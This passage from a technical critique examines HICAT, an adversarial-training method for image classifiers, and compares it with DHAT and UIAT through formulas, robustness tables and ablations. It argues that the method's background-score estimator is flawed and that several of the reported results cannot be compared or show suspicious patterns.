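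One of their examples is a snowplow, which is easier to recognize in a snowy scene. DHAT gave the correct class 70.4% confidence, and their new method, high-confidence causally aligned training (HICAT), gave it 90.4%. HICAT, which appeared in June 2026, keeps DHAT's two added terms but sets their strength for each image by estimating whether the background helps or harms recognition.

The estimate comes from a comparison before adversarial training begins. HICAT fills the foreground with random noise to get a background-only picture $x'$, and a separate classifier gives the probability of the correct label for the full picture and for $x'$. With $d = p_y(x) - p_y(x')$, the published score simplifies to

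$$b(x) = \frac{d}{|d| + \xi}$$

where $\xi$ is a constant that prevents division by zero. A second small network learns to predict this score from the image alone, from 1,000 sampled images on CIFAR-10. Its prediction $g(x)$ lies between $-1$ and $+1$. During adversarial training, HICAT subtracts a share $w$ of the background logits:

$$\check{z}^* = \check{z} - w(x)\,\check{z}_B, \qquad w(x) = \frac{1 - g(x)}{2}$$

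A score of $-1$ gives full subtraction, as in DHAT, and a score of $+1$ gives none. The orthogonality term has a weight of $1 - |g(x)|$, so it is strongest when the estimate is uncertain.

The table compares AutoAttack accuracy on a WRN-28-10, with the reported gap in brackets.

| Dataset | UIAT | DHAT | HICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.17% (7.92) | 53.10% (3.51) | 54.56% (2.86) |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.03% (11.70) | 30.17% (4.24) | 31.24% (3.12) |
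| ImageNet | 40.18% (14.68) | 41.70% (9.53) | 42.85% (8.72) |

HICAT also has the highest natural accuracy of the three on every dataset, including 85.92% on CIFAR-10, where UIAT reaches 82.94%.

To find out whether the estimates matter, Luo and colleagues replaced them with cruder weights on CIFAR-10:

| Weights | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at half subtraction | 83.51% | 52.99% | 4.85 |
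| One weight per class | 84.62% | 53.73% | 3.22 |
| One weight per image | 85.92% | 54.56% | 2.86 |

Each refinement improves all three measures. Half subtraction does no better than DHAT's full subtraction (52.99% vs. 53.10%), so a smaller correction alone is not enough. The fixed version also keeps the orthogonality term at full strength, so the comparison changes two weights at once.

### What the estimator measures

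The score is positive whenever the model assigns higher confidence to the full image than to the background alone, which mainly shows that the object matters. Luo and colleagues interpret a positive score as a sign that the background is supportive or neutral, which doesn't match the formula.

The size of the difference hardly counts either. If $\xi$ is tiny, as its purpose suggests, $b(x)$ is almost exactly $+1$ or $-1$:

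| Confidence, full picture | Confidence, background alone | Score | Share subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | about +1 | none |
| 90% | 85% | about +1 | none |
| 60% | 70% | about −1 | all |

The middle row shows the case that worried Zhang, Weng and colleagues, in which a network gets nearly all its confidence from the background. HICAT would leave the target unchanged in this case. Removing the background instead of the object, as in the ImageNet test, would come closer to measuring whether the background helps.

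The predictor's published accuracy suggests that negative scores are rare. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.89 with the true scores and a mean squared error of 0.035. The error must be at least $1 - 0.89^2$ times the variance of the scores, so the variance is at most 0.17. If all scores are close to $+1$ or $-1$, at most about 4% of images can have the rarer sign. The more common sign is presumably positive, since hiding the object usually lowers confidence.

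For most images, HICAT would then subtract almost nothing and nearly switch off the orthogonality term. This would make it close to UIAT without the running average, so its gain of 2.39 points over UIAT is hard to explain. The code may compute the score differently or use a much larger $\xi$. Anyone reimplementing HICAT should check the distribution of the weights before training.

### How far to trust the repairs

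HICAT depends on a pretrained robust model for its masks. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the Grad-CAM maps come from a ResNet-18 in RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained networks. The maps only show which image regions most influence that model's predictions, but they still give HICAT outside information that UIAT and the other baselines don't have.

Better masks also remove HICAT's robustness lead over DHAT. The table combines the two papers' CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack. Integrated gradients is another way to map influential pixels, and SOLO is a segmentation network.

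| Source of the masks | DHAT | HICAT | HICAT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 53.10% | 54.56% | 1.46 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.04% | 55.08% | 2.04 |
| SOLO | 54.93% | 55.62% | 0.69 |
| SAM | 56.38% | 56.10% | −0.28 |

With SAM masks, HICAT still has higher natural accuracy (87.42% vs. 85.65%). If its estimator distinguished useful backgrounds from harmful ones, it would probably help most when the masks separate background from object accurately.

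The comparison of gaps is uncertain too. Luo and colleagues say they measure the gap under ten-step PGD unless they state otherwise, but their 3.51-point gap for DHAT is from AutoAttack. If HICAT's 2.86-point gap is from PGD, the two figures aren't comparable.

Other results are repeated without explanation. In the HICAT ablation on a ResNet-18, the complete method scores 79.28% on natural images, 57.21% under PGD and 50.25% under AutoAttack. The DHAT ablation has the same three figures, although the gaps differ (2.07 vs. 0.81 points). One row of the HICAT ablation also appears to add only the estimator, with both loss terms off. The estimator can't affect training in that case, yet AutoAttack accuracy rises by 0.49 points, almost as much as the 0.61 to 0.63 points attributed to the estimator when one of the terms is on.

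The results on two further datasets are stranger. These are the AutoAttack accuracies:

| Dataset | MART | UIAT | DHAT | HICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.67% | 52.17% | 53.10% | 54.56% |
| SVHN | 70.34% | 71.84% | 72.77% | 74.23% |
| MNIST | 91.27% | 92.77% | 93.70% | 95.16% |

For every method, the SVHN figure is exactly 19.67 points higher than the CIFAR-10 figure, and the MNIST figure is exactly 40.60 points higher than the CIFAR-10 figure. The two groups' other tables also have constant differences. Because of this pattern, the SVHN and MNIST rows can't count as evidence that the repairs work on other datasets.

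All four people who wrote the DHAT paper also co-wrote the HICAT paper, which has six authors. No other group appears to have published a test of either method. A useful replication would train UIAT, DHAT and HICAT several times with the same masks, and add a version of UIAT with softened targets and one with random masks. It would then test all of them on pictures with swapped backgrounds.
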